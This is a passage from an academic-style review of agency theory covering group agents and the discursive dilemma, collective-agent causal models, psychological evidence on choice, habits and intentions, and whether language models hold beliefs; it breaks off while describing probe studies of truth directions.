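He also counts ant colonies and beehives as group agents, although each ant plays its part more or less automatically. Human members must knowingly go along with what the group requires of them, but they needn't like it. Someone who works for a company to avoid starvation can still be a member of the group agent, as long as she foresees that her work contributes to what the company does. A group agent therefore needs less commitment from its members than Bratman's shared intention does, but much more organisation.

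### Three judges and two premises

To have a single set of attitudes, a group needs a way to form them from what its members think. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed that majority voting, the obvious method, can go wrong in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses their example, in which a defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

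| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge has applied the law correctly to his or her own view of the facts. But if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This happens because judges 1 and 3 think there was a contract, judges 2 and 3 think there was a breach, and only judge 3 thinks both.

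Any group that has to answer connected questions can face this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, even if the questions come up months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to cut other spending. If a majority says no, the party has three policies, each backed by a majority, that it can't carry out together without borrowing.

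### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that meets three modest conditions can solve the problem.

They consider a group of at least two people, who judge at least two separate propositions *P* and *Q*, the combined proposition "*P* and *Q*", and its denial. Each person's judgements are complete (for every proposition, she accepts either it or its denial), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from what she accepts, if it is one of the propositions under consideration). A rule takes everybody's judgements and produces one set for the group. The conditions are:

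- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of judgements that meet these standards.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

No rule that meets all three conditions always produces a set of group judgements that is complete, consistent and deductively closed.

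The judges' votes are enough to prove this for a group of three. Let *P* be "there was a contract" and *Q* be "there was a breach". Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the court accepts a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. *P*, *Q* and the denial of "*P* and *Q*" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "*P* and *Q*", which implies *P*, and it has rejected *P*.

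Similar arguments work for groups of other sizes. In a group with an even number of members, half might accept "*P* and *Q*" and half its denial. The two propositions then have equal support, so the group has to accept both or neither.

### Ways out and what they cost

A court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion. Here it would find that there was a contract and a breach, and hold the defendant liable. This premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because the judgement on liability depends on votes about other questions. Pauer-Studer reports that List and Pettit, in their 2011 book, treat relaxing systematicity as the most promising escape because it lets a group reach its conclusions for reasons. One drawback is that the court finds the defendant liable even though two of its three judges think otherwise. Members also have to agree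 on which propositions are the premises, and for some groups this is as controversial as the decision itself.

The group can also take the questions in order and let earlier answers bind later ones. If the judges vote on the contract and then the breach, they must find the defendant liable. If they vote on the contract and then liability, they must deny that there was a breach, and if they begin with breach and liability, they must deny that there was a contract. The votes are the same each time, but the majority loses on whichever question comes last, so whoever sets the order can decide the case.

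The political party can reduce the influence of the agenda by revising earlier judgements. In September it might keep its other spending and drop the tax cut it announced in January. Its policies are then consistent, and it is no longer bound to the tax cut just because it discussed taxes first. But it has abandoned a policy that a majority supported, and people who relied on the January announcement have reason to trust it less. The votes also don't determine which policy to drop, so the members need another way to choose.

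The court could instead give up anonymity by always adopting judge 3's opinions, which would make its judgements as consistent as hers. A group can also give up completeness by accepting only what a large majority supports. List and Pettit report that consistency is guaranteed if the majority has to be larger than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members, where *k* is the number of questions. With three questions and three judges, the judges must be unanimous. They don't all agree on any question in this case, so the court would not reach a verdict.

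Sometimes the members' opinions happen to prevent the problem. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the majority's judgements match hers and are as consistent as hers. Discussion might produce this pattern, but a group can't rely on that.

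### Whether the group's attitudes are its own

Under premise-based voting, a group can accept something that all its members reject. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the employees who own a company decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

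| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the premises, the company will give up the pay rise, although every employee thinks it shouldn't. A second company whose employees had the same opinions might vote directly on the pay rise and keep it. So we can't work out a company's view of the pay rise just from its members' views. Realists about group agents conclude that a group's attitudes are its own, and that we need them to explain what it does.

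Pauer-Studer writes that List and Pettit hold that group agents exist "over and above" their members but deny that a group has a life separate from them. The group's attitudes supervene on what its members contribute, so the attitudes can't differ unless those contributions differ in some way. The two companies differ because their employees have adopted different ways of voting.

Realists have to show more than this gap between the group and its members, because a group can have a property that none of its members has without being an agent. For example, the households in Ana's street may average 1.5 children although no household has 1.5. The company's judgement counts as an attitude because of what the company goes on to do. It buys the guard, cites the danger when someone asks why pay hasn't risen, and has to take the danger into account when it next discusses safety. The case for realism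 therefore depends more on Pettit's requirement that a group be organised to act across many situations than on the discursive dilemma.

The result also depends on the employees voting sincerely. Employee 1 knows how the others will vote and doesn't want to lose her pay rise. If she votes that the danger isn't serious, only employee 3 will vote that it is, and the company will keep the pay rise. Either of the others could do something similar, and all three have a reason to, because they want the same result. Employee 1's vote would bring the company into agreement with its members about pay, but it would also put the company on record as judging that the danger isn't serious, although two of the three employees think it is. That judgement may well affect what the company does later, but we can explain how it came about only by looking at what the employees wanted.

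### Whether only members act

Kirk Ludwig holds that only individuals are agents and that talk of groups acting is a manner of speaking. Some actions are primitive, meaning that a person doesn't perform them by doing something else, as when Ana raises her arm to vote. A group does everything through its members, so it performs no primitive actions and, Ludwig concludes, no actions at all. When we say that the association cleared its hall, we should mean only that its members did things that together cleared it.

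Manuel Velasquez makes a similar argument about companies. He holds that an act originates with someone whose intention directly moves his or her own body, and that a company has no body. He is especially concerned that blaming the company may let the people who made the decision escape blame.

Both arguments assume that an agent's actions can't consist entirely of the actions of other agents. List and Pettit's functional definition contains no such restriction. It requires only states that represent, states that motivate and a capacity to act on them. Pettit's ant colony seems to pursue goals when it searches for food, moves its nest and defends itself, even though it consists of smaller agents. Ludwig could say that the colony's agency is a manner of speaking too, but he would then need a reason for the restriction that doesn't assume his conclusion.

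The two sides can agree about who voted and who rang the roofer. The association's policies and procedures are a better guide to what it will do about a leak next winter than its present members' opinions, since those members may have left by then. But Velasquez is right that "the association" is an incomplete answer when we ask who agreed to an unsafe repair. A realist can accept this, because Pettit holds that members remain individually answerable for what they do on the group's behalf.

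### Whether a group agent needs norms

Pauer-Studer agrees that organisations are agents but thinks that List and Pettit explain them in the wrong order. A procedure for combining members' attitudes is a means to the group's ends, so the group must be an agent before it can judge which procedure suits it. Its choice depends on what kind of organisation it takes itself to be and on the norms it accepts. A court, for example, has to give reasons for its verdicts, so it has grounds to vote on each premise, whereas a walking club can just vote on where to walk.

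Her complaint about critical reflection also applies here. List and Pettit introduce such reflection after relaxing systematicity, because the group then needs a reason to prefer one procedure to another. She argues that no purely functional account can explain how a group makes that choice.

But a group need not choose its own procedure. Founders can write one into the constitution before the association exists, and a legislature can impose one on a court. People don't choose how their brains form beliefs either, and only later learn to criticise the results. So a group could begin as an agent in the functional sense and develop norms afterwards. Pauer-Studer's objection is stronger against the claim that such a group is already accountable for what it does. Pettit seems to think more is needed, since the last of his five elements is a capacity to make and honour commitments, which a robot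 that only sets fallen bottles upright lacks.

### One decision-maker in place of many

Jørgensen and colleagues ask whether treating a group as one rational agent correctly predicts its behaviour, leaving aside norms and members' states of mind. They use causal models with mechanism variables, which record the rules that connect ordinary variables to their causes. A decision rule is an agent with a given utility function if it responds rationally to that function however the other mechanisms are set. They mainly use best-response rationality, under which the rule must maximise expected utility given everything else in the model.

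To find out whether a group is an agent, they compare two models. The detailed one includes every member, and the simple one has a single decision-maker. A translation specifies which variables in the detailed model correspond to each variable in the simple one, how their values match, and which experiment on the simple model corresponds to each experiment on the detailed one. If τ translates values and ω translates experiments, the simple model is faithful when, for every experiment *y* that the translation covers,

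τ(result of *y* in the detailed model) = result of ω(*y*) in the simple model.

In other words, doing the experiment on all the members and then summarising the result gives the same probability for each outcome as summarising the experiment and doing it on the single decision-maker. The group is a collective agent if the simple model is faithful and its decision-maker is an agent.

Their main example is an actor-critic program, which learns by trial and error. Its actor chooses what to do, and its critic predicts how much reward each choice will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility depends on how accurate that prediction is. The program as a whole seems to seek reward, even though neither part has the reward itself as its goal.

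A restaurant could work the same way. The cook wants only a high score from the taster, and the taster wants only to predict whether customers will praise the food. A soufflé rises 20% of the time with recipe A and 70% of the time with recipe B. Customers praise 90% of the soufflés that rise and 10% of those that don't. An accurate taster will give the recipes these scores:

Recipe A: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

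Recipe B: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The cook therefore uses recipe B. If customers' tastes reverse, and they praise 90% of the flat soufflés and 10% of the others, the scores change to 0.74 and 0.34, and the cook switches to recipe A. A single person who wanted praise from customers would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match whatever the probabilities are, so the simple model is faithful and its one agent maximises the reward. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that actor-critic programs could be seen this way, but had not explained why.

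The translation doesn't cover every experiment. The simple model has no variable for the taster, so it can't represent what happens if a rival bribes her to give flat soufflés high scores. The cook would follow her scores and the customers would complain. The pair act as one agent who wants praise, but only as long as nobody interferes with the link between them.

### When no collective agent emerges

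Having the same goal isn't enough to make two people a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a game with the same payoffs as Ana and Ben's choice between the café and the bus shelter. If Ana and Ben each just choose the best response to the other, they may end up at either place. A single agent who controlled both would always choose the café, so the simple model makes a wrong prediction.

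The result changes if Ana and Ben are rational in a different way, each choosing as if the other will see the choice and respond to it. Ana then picks the café because she assumes Ben will follow, and Ben does the same. They now behave as one agent would. Team reasoning would have the same effect if both could count on it, so whether two people form a collective agent can depend on how they reason as well as what they want.

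Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group's decision in the simple model isn't a non-trivial agent if none of the mechanisms behind the decision ever responds to changes in the other mechanisms. A non-trivial agent is one whose policy changes between at least two settings. For example, a heating system made up of a hundred thermostats that never adapt can't itself adapt.

The proposition requires every setting of the simple model's mechanisms to correspond to some experiment on the detailed one. The simple model must also distinguish all the circumstances to which the decision responds. For example, some of the thermostats might turn on the heat below 18 degrees and others only below 10, while the simple model records both 15 and 5 degrees as "cold". If the climate then changes so that cold days are usually close to 5 degrees, more of the thermostats will turn on the heat when it is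 "cold". The system will seem to have changed its policy, although every thermostat still follows the same rule.

This result is limited, as Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a first example. It covers groups whose members never adapt, but gives no way to predict which groups of adaptable members will become collective agents.

### Votes in five countries

In a simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues tested how well different ways of voting turn a country into a single agent. A thousand simulated citizens lived in five countries, and each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

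*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* was her own country's pollution, *Q* was the total for all five countries, and *a*, *b* and *d* varied from citizen to citizen. The researchers then reduced *a*, the benefit that citizens got from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might do.

In the simple model, each country was one agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers used it to predict pollution in 500 new cases and compared its errors with those of a baseline that ignored the changes in preferences. The table shows the average errors across cases, added up over the five countries.

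| How each country votes | Error of the simple model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to report honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Adding up utilities of this form gives another utility of the same form, so the researchers knew beforehand that each country would behave exactly like one agent. The 95% figure therefore mainly tests the neural network. The median vote is a more informative test, because the researchers did not know an exact utility function for the country in advance, and the simple model still removed most of the error.

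Under the random dictator method, one citizen drawn by lot decides for the whole country. Each decision is consistent because a single rational person makes it, but the next draw may put somebody with different preferences in charge. Pettit and Schweikard require a group agent to have a centre of attitudes that lasts from one vote to the next, and the country has none. Some of the error, however, comes from the lottery itself. The test compared the prediction with the result of each draw, and no forecast based on tax changes could be used to predict who would be drawn. A single agent who made decisions by lottery would also be hard to predict in this way.

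### Collective agents without shared intentions

The cook and the taster can form a collective agent without intending anything together. The cook needn't care whether the taster's predictions are accurate, and neither needs plans that mesh with the other's. If the taster resigned without notice, the model would not imply that she had wronged the cook. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that buyers and sellers in a market, or flowers and pollinating insects, might also be worth viewing as one agent. Flowers have no intentions, so they cannot share any with the insects. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all that agency involves.

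Their account therefore doesn't distinguish some cases that Bratman's conditions do. If Ana and Ben pushed a table down the street from opposite sides of a screen, each unaware of the other but adjusting to how the table moved, a model with one table-mover might predict the table's path very well, and equally well if they had planned the trip together.

People can also share an intention without being a collective agent in this sense. If Ana and Ben meet at the bus shelter because each expected the other to go there, they have carried out their shared intention, but a single agent with their preferences would have acted differently.

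## How well the models describe people

Jørgensen and colleagues judged groups by comparing them with an ideal single agent. Individual people don't always behave like an ideal agent either, and they depart from it to different degrees in their preferences, goal-directed actions, intentions and commitments. A model that people depart from may still be useful as an idealisation or a norm.

### The Allais choices

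A cautious Ana, choosing between medical lotteries, took guaranteed relief if it was available and gambled if it wasn't. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested the same pattern with money in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked 72 people to make two hypothetical choices in Israeli pounds, when a typical family in Israel earned about 3,000 pounds a month.

| Option | Chance of 2,500 | Chance of 2,400 | Chance of nothing | Chose it |
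|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, cautious | 0 | 1 | 0 | 82% |
| First choice, bold | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 18% |
| Second choice, cautious | 0 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 17% |
| Second choice, bold | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 83% |

Set the utility of nothing at 0. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers the cautious option in the first choice must satisfy

*u*(2,400) > 0.33 × *u*(2,500) + 0.66 × *u*(2,400).

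Subtracting 0.66 × *u*(2,400) from both sides gives

0.34 × *u*(2,400) > 0.33 × *u*(2,500).

Preferring the bold option in the second choice requires the opposite. Yet 61% of the participants were cautious first and bold second.

They broke the independence axiom. Both choices give a person a 34% chance of getting the option she picks, either 2,400 for certain or a 33 in 34 chance of 2,500. The choices differ only in what happens the other 66% of the time, when she gets 2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option she picks. Independence requires her to ignore that difference. The answers don't show that anyone's preferences are incomplete or intransitive, since Buchak's formula for attitudes to risk satisfies the completeness and transitivity axioms and still produces the pattern.

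Carelessness alone can't explain these figures. Under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers the cautious option in one choice prefers it in the other. Random slips could produce a large majority for the cautious option in one choice and a large majority for the bold option in the other only if people chose against their own preference more than half the time.

Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated Kahneman and Tversky's study in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results held for 94% of the questions, although some were weaker. But in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), a review of 81 experiments, Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko found that the Allais pattern was most likely to appear when the payoffs were large and hypothetical and the middle prize was close to the top one, as in Kahneman and Tversky's questions.

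People may be taking a shortcut. In the second choice, chances of 0.33 and 0.34 look much the same, so people may ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. In the first choice, the difference of 0.01 is harder to ignore because it separates a certainty from a risk. If so, people should want to correct their answers once they see the conflict. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They gave participants an incentive to say which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them where their choices conflicted with those axioms. Many participants wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to do so.

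In 1974, however, Paul Slovic and Tversky found that most students who broke the independence axiom went on breaking it after reading an argument for it. So some people who break the axiom seem to be making a mistake by their own standards, while others may have the kind of attitude to risk that Buchak defends. Either way, the axiom poorly describes choices between a large certain gain and a gamble, though it remains a reasonable idealisation where nothing is certain and the stakes are modest. Whether it is also a norm depends on arguments such as the one about Ana's choices over time.

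### Does the action stop when its result loses value?

People's preferences between lotteries show what they want, but not whether those desires control their actions. Ana's habit of locking her front door, for example, may no longer depend on her wanting the flat to be secure.

Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science quotes definitions from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson that make this difference testable. A goal-directed process uses a representation of what the action causes, which functions as a belief, and a representation of how valuable that result is now, which functions as a desire. In a habitual process, past rewards have strengthened a direct link between a situation and a response, with no representation of the result.

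Psychologists tell the two processes apart by a method called outcome devaluation:

1. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, they make the pellets less attractive, by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them.
3. They return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses, without delivering any pellets.

The rat gets no pellets during the test, so it can't learn then that pressing now brings something it doesn't want. If it presses less, it must be combining what it learned about the lever with how it now values the food. Rats do press less after moderate training, but they keep pressing after much longer training, so the belief-desire account seems to fit them only early in training. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) notes that experimenters have not always replicated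 the effect of long training, which makes it less secure than textbooks suggest.

### Five attempts to create a habit

*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) reports the best-known human version. Thirty-one people in a brain scanner pressed keys to earn two snacks. Sixteen of them trained for one day and 15 for three. They then ate as much as they wanted of one snack and went back to the keys, which no longer earned anything. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, but the three-day group did not. The difference was large (effect size 0.78).

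For several years, Tricomi and colleagues' experiment was the only one to show that longer training produces habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to produce the effect between 2011 and 2016. The last two closely copied Tricomi and colleagues' procedure.

| What participants worked for | People | How the result lost its value | Training compared |
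|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | Experimenters disconnected one electrode | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | Experimenters removed one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Fictitious coins | 43 | Instructions announced that some coins now lost points | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | Participants ate their fill of one | 1 or 3 days |
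| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | Participants ate their fill of one | 1 or 3 days |

In all five experiments, people cut back more on the response that no longer served a purpose. In the shock experiment, they reduced it by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the response that still protected them. Longer training didn't reliably make people less flexible in any experiment. The noise experiment came closest to showing such an effect, because people given 48 trials differed from those given 4, but people given 96 did not. In the coin experiment and both snack experiments, the results were about four times as probable if the length of training made no difference as if it did.

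De Wit and colleagues chose groups large enough that they would probably detect an effect about half as large as the original one. They mention some differences from the original study that might matter. They reminded participants every day that they could stop pressing, and they didn't put anyone in a noisy, possibly stressful scanner. Rani Gera and colleagues later repeated the experiment in a scanner, and Eva Pool and colleagues repeated it at several sites. Neither team found an effect of longer training.

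### Habit or a different desire?

Pool and Gera's teams noticed that most people in both groups kept pressing for the snack they had eaten. They concluded that the task is so good at creating habits that one day is enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it at once, so they could save it for later. Others might have pressed out of boredom, or stopped eating before they were full to avoid seeming greedy to the experimenter.

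To make the loss of value harder to miss, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each worth money. After training, they announced that one of the two would now reduce a participant's earnings. Of 107 students, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. The length of training again made no difference, and most students in both groups adjusted. The researchers had predicted that the students would form a single goal-directed group. A statistical analysis instead divided them into two, but those who failed to adjust also tended to have misunderstood the announcement. When the researchers re-examined the data from Pool's and Gera's teams, they found that people who still liked the food were again more likely to keep pressing for it.

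An observer has the same difficulty with a mouse and a piece of cheese. Someone who keeps pressing may have no goal, or may have one that the experimenter didn't list. The correlations make the second explanation more likely for this task, though they don't show that everyone who kept pressing had a reason.

Changing the test hasn't helped much. Experimenters can weaken the connection between the action and its result instead of making the result less valuable, but *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports that this is no better at revealing habits. Laboratory training may also be too short to form habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) points out that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, in familiar surroundings. One diary study found that they took an average of 66 days, with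 a range from 18 to 254.

Giving people less time to respond has produced clearer results. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), participants had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those who had practised one set for much longer were biased towards it when they responded within about half a second to a second, but the bias largely disappeared when they took two and a half to three seconds. This suggests that practice does create habits, but that people usually override them if they have time.

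Habits also affect behaviour outside the laboratory. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema kept eating it when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit made no such difference. So the belief-desire model describes people well when they have a few seconds to think and something has clearly changed, but it is an idealisation for quick, well-practised acts in familiar places. Ana is more likely to leave the door unlocked for Ben, who is coming round without a key, if she pauses with her hand on it than if she is running for the bus.

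### From intention to behaviour

Ana might also intend to ring the surgery but never do it. Researchers can't measure how much intentions affect behaviour just by asking people what they intend and then checking what they do, because someone who intends to exercise probably exercised last month too. The habit could explain both the intention and the later exercise.

Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran avoided this problem in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006). They combined 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened the intentions of one group and compared its later behaviour with that of a control group. They measured each difference by *d*, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average difference was 0.66 for intention but only 0.36 for behaviour. If scores follow a normal curve, about 75% of the people with strengthened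 intentions scored above the control group's average for intention, and about 64% scored above its average for behaviour.

Intentions had less effect on behaviour when people had little control over it and when the circumstances favoured habits. The figures don't mean that people abandoned about half of their intentions. Most such studies ask participants to rate how strongly they intend something, and Bratman's intentions don't come in degrees in that way. A higher rating may reflect a stronger desire without any decision. The interventions may also have changed behaviour in other ways, such as by making people more confident, in which case 0.36 overestimates the effect of the intentions.

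Even with these reservations, the results fit poorly with Cohen and Levesque's logic as a description of people. Their definition implies that someone who forgets to ring the surgery never had a persistent goal of ringing it. The idea of commitment still holds as a norm, though, because people who forget to do what they intended usually regard this as a failure, and they don't conclude that they never intended it.

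### If-then plans

Peter Gollwitzer proposed a simple remedy he called an implementation intention, a plan of the form "If situation *x* arises, I will do *y*." Ana might decide, "If I sit down with my coffee on Wednesday morning, I will ring the surgery." She has chosen a means and linked it to something she will notice.

In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants. People who formed implementation intentions were better at achieving their goals than people who only had the goals, with an average effect of *d* = 0.65. *The when and how of planning* (2025), by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer, covers 642 tests. The average effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 across different kinds of outcome, and they were larger when people were highly motivated and when the plans had an if-then form.

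Field experiments have had more modest results. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) studied 3,272 employees of a company that offered free flu vaccinations. All received a letter with the clinic times, and 33.1% of those whose letter contained no further prompt were vaccinated. The rate was 4.2 percentage points higher among people whose letter also invited them to write down a date and time. Inviting people to write down only a date had no statistically significant effect. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) asked 877 people about going to the gym. Half wrote down the days and times they would go over the next two weeks, and they went no more often than the others.

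One difference is that getting vaccinated takes a single visit, which is easy to forget, whereas going to the gym takes repeated effort, which a reminder doesn't reduce. Neither experiment used a strict if-then sentence, so they don't quite test Gollwitzer's method. But they do show that writing down a time and place doesn't reliably produce the effects found in the laboratory.

The findings on if-then plans support Bratman's claim that settling the means in advance has an effect that wanting the end alone does not. They also suggest that many people, unlike the doctoral student with her final paperwork, are too confident that they will form an intention when the time comes. These people are means-end coherent, but they would do better if they decided sooner.

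### People against a planner without intentions

People often drop intentions over days and weeks that they would have done well to keep, but over a few seconds they can keep intentions that they would do better to drop. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared people with a program that had goals but no intentions. Both played games on a 15-by-15 grid, in which they had to reach either of two equally good restaurants in as few steps as possible. The instructions never mentioned intentions or commitment.

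The program received the same reward at either restaurant. At each step it calculated, with some random error, which move had the highest expected reward from its current position, regardless of which restaurant it had been heading for. It was therefore like Ana when she has two equally good appointments and only a ranking to go by.

In the first experiment, 50 students knew that random drifts would sometimes push them off course. In the last round, as soon as a student took a step that showed which restaurant she was heading for, a planned drift pushed her the other way, so that the other restaurant was closer. Even so, 35 of the 50 students went on to their original restaurant, while the program did so in none of its 50 simulations. The effect size, Cramér's φ, was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all rounds, students who took longer to reveal their choice were more likely to stick to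 it.

In the second experiment, 20 students played on maps with a crossroads, where one path led to only one of the restaurants and another, equally short, kept both within reach. The program favored neither path. Students who came to the crossroads after four steps took the path that closed off one restaurant 86% of the time. In an online replication with 31 people, the figure was 64%, but when the crossroads came at the start, only 34% took that path. Another 30 people, playing on nearly identical maps where both paths kept both restaurants within reach, had no clear preference. So people seem to keep their options open until they have made up their minds, and then to prefer fewer options.

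In the last experiment, 20 students ate dots on a screen. It always showed two dots, because a new one appeared whenever they ate one. When the old dot and the new one were equally far away, students chose the old one an estimated 57% of the time. They also set off towards it sooner, after an average of 353 milliseconds, compared with 405 for the new one. They had apparently begun to plan for the second dot before they ate the first. When the old dot was five steps further away than the new one, they still chose it 17% of the time, compared with 4% for a new dot that was five steps further away.

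The planner therefore fails to reproduce three things that people do: they persist after a setback, give up options they no longer plan to use, and favour a goal they chose earlier. This doesn't rule out every model based on desires. People find it tiring to make a new plan, but the program's calculations didn't account for that effort. With a small penalty for changing plans, a model without intentions would probably also persist and favour the goal it chose earlier.

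The crossroads are harder to explain this way. Cheng and colleagues point out that someone who picked a restaurant at random and headed for it would have no reason to avoid a path that also led to the other. Ruling out one restaurant might save a planner effort, but comparing the paths also takes effort, and people could have made the same saving at the start, where they preferred to keep both options. The researchers suggest that, even when alone, people also act so that others can tell what they are doing. They mention a follow-up study in which people persisted more when someone was watching, which fits this suggestion, but the 2023 experiments were not designed to test it.

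Commitment is thus a good description of what people do in these games, though most of the players were students at one Chinese university. Other researchers have found a similar persistence in adults and in children aged four to six, who kept helping one cartoon kitten after helping another had become easier. As a norm, commitment is easier to justify as a general habit than in each case. The students who walked on to the further restaurant wasted a few steps, and they could have made a new plan at a glance because the grid was almost empty. But much of ordinary life is closer to the slowly changing worlds in which Kinny and Georgeff's bold robots did better than the cautious ones.

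## How well the models describe artificial agents

Suppose Ana asks a computer program to arrange for her tooth to be filled. A BDI program would have a stored belief that she has a dentist, a goal, and a stack of partly completed plans. A reinforcement learner would have tried many ways of booking, probably in a simulation, and gradually come to favour those that earned a reward. A bare language model, trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, would write an answer to her request and then stop.

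A program of the fourth kind runs a language model in a loop. It passes the model's output to tools such as a calendar, returns the results to the model, and keeps notes for later steps. Foster (2026) says in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that these systems differ from most earlier automation because they work out a course of action after someone gives them a goal. An automated trading system may run unattended for months, but it follows a strategy its designers chose beforehand.

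| System | Where its beliefs might be | Where its goals might be | Where its intentions might be |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI program | Its store of beliefs | Goals that a programmer or user enters | Its stack of plans |
| Reinforcement learner | Its learned estimates, or a model of its surroundings | Whatever training led it to pursue | Usually no separate state |
| Bare language model | Its internal activity while it processes text | Its training, or the request in front of it | The text it has written so far |
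| Language model in a loop | The same, plus its notes | The same, plus its assigned task | A plan in its notes |

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model describes BDI programs well because programmers based those programs on it. For the other three kinds, researchers have to find out whether anything functions as a belief, a goal or an intention.

### Whether a language model could have beliefs

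In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only generates statistically likely continuations of text. Knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is not the same as knowing a fact about stars. Shanahan thought it at least made sense to ask whether a larger system built around the model had beliefs, but he concluded that a simple chatbot did not.

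Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reply that this argument confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproducing rather than for believing truths, but people who could tell where the food was had an advantage. Similarly, a model might predict text better if it kept track of which statements were true, though it might also manage without doing so. List quotes their conclusion that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter".

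It is an empirical matter only if we know what to look for. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a state can represent something without being a belief. When Ana imagines a painless filling, for example, she represents one without believing that she will get it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a belief-like state in a language model, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

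- accuracy: it generally marks true statements as true and false ones as false;
- coherence: its verdicts on related statements fit together;
- uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects;
- use: the model draws on it when producing its output.

They recommend looking for such a state inside the model. An experimenter can find out which of two things a person thinks is more likely by offering her a dollar for a correct bet. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. But researchers can inspect and alter every number in a model's calculations, which nobody can do with a brain.

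### Looking inside

The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that learns to sort true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that a simple probe could do this across different topics and sentence structures. In effect, they had found a "truth direction" along which the model's activity differed between true and false statements.

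Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested how general these directions are. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Earlier researchers had generally looked at one chosen layer, but Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of four small models. The statements ranged from "The city of Paris is in France" to counting problems about lists of cities and sums with up to three operations. The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means it always ranked the false statement higher.

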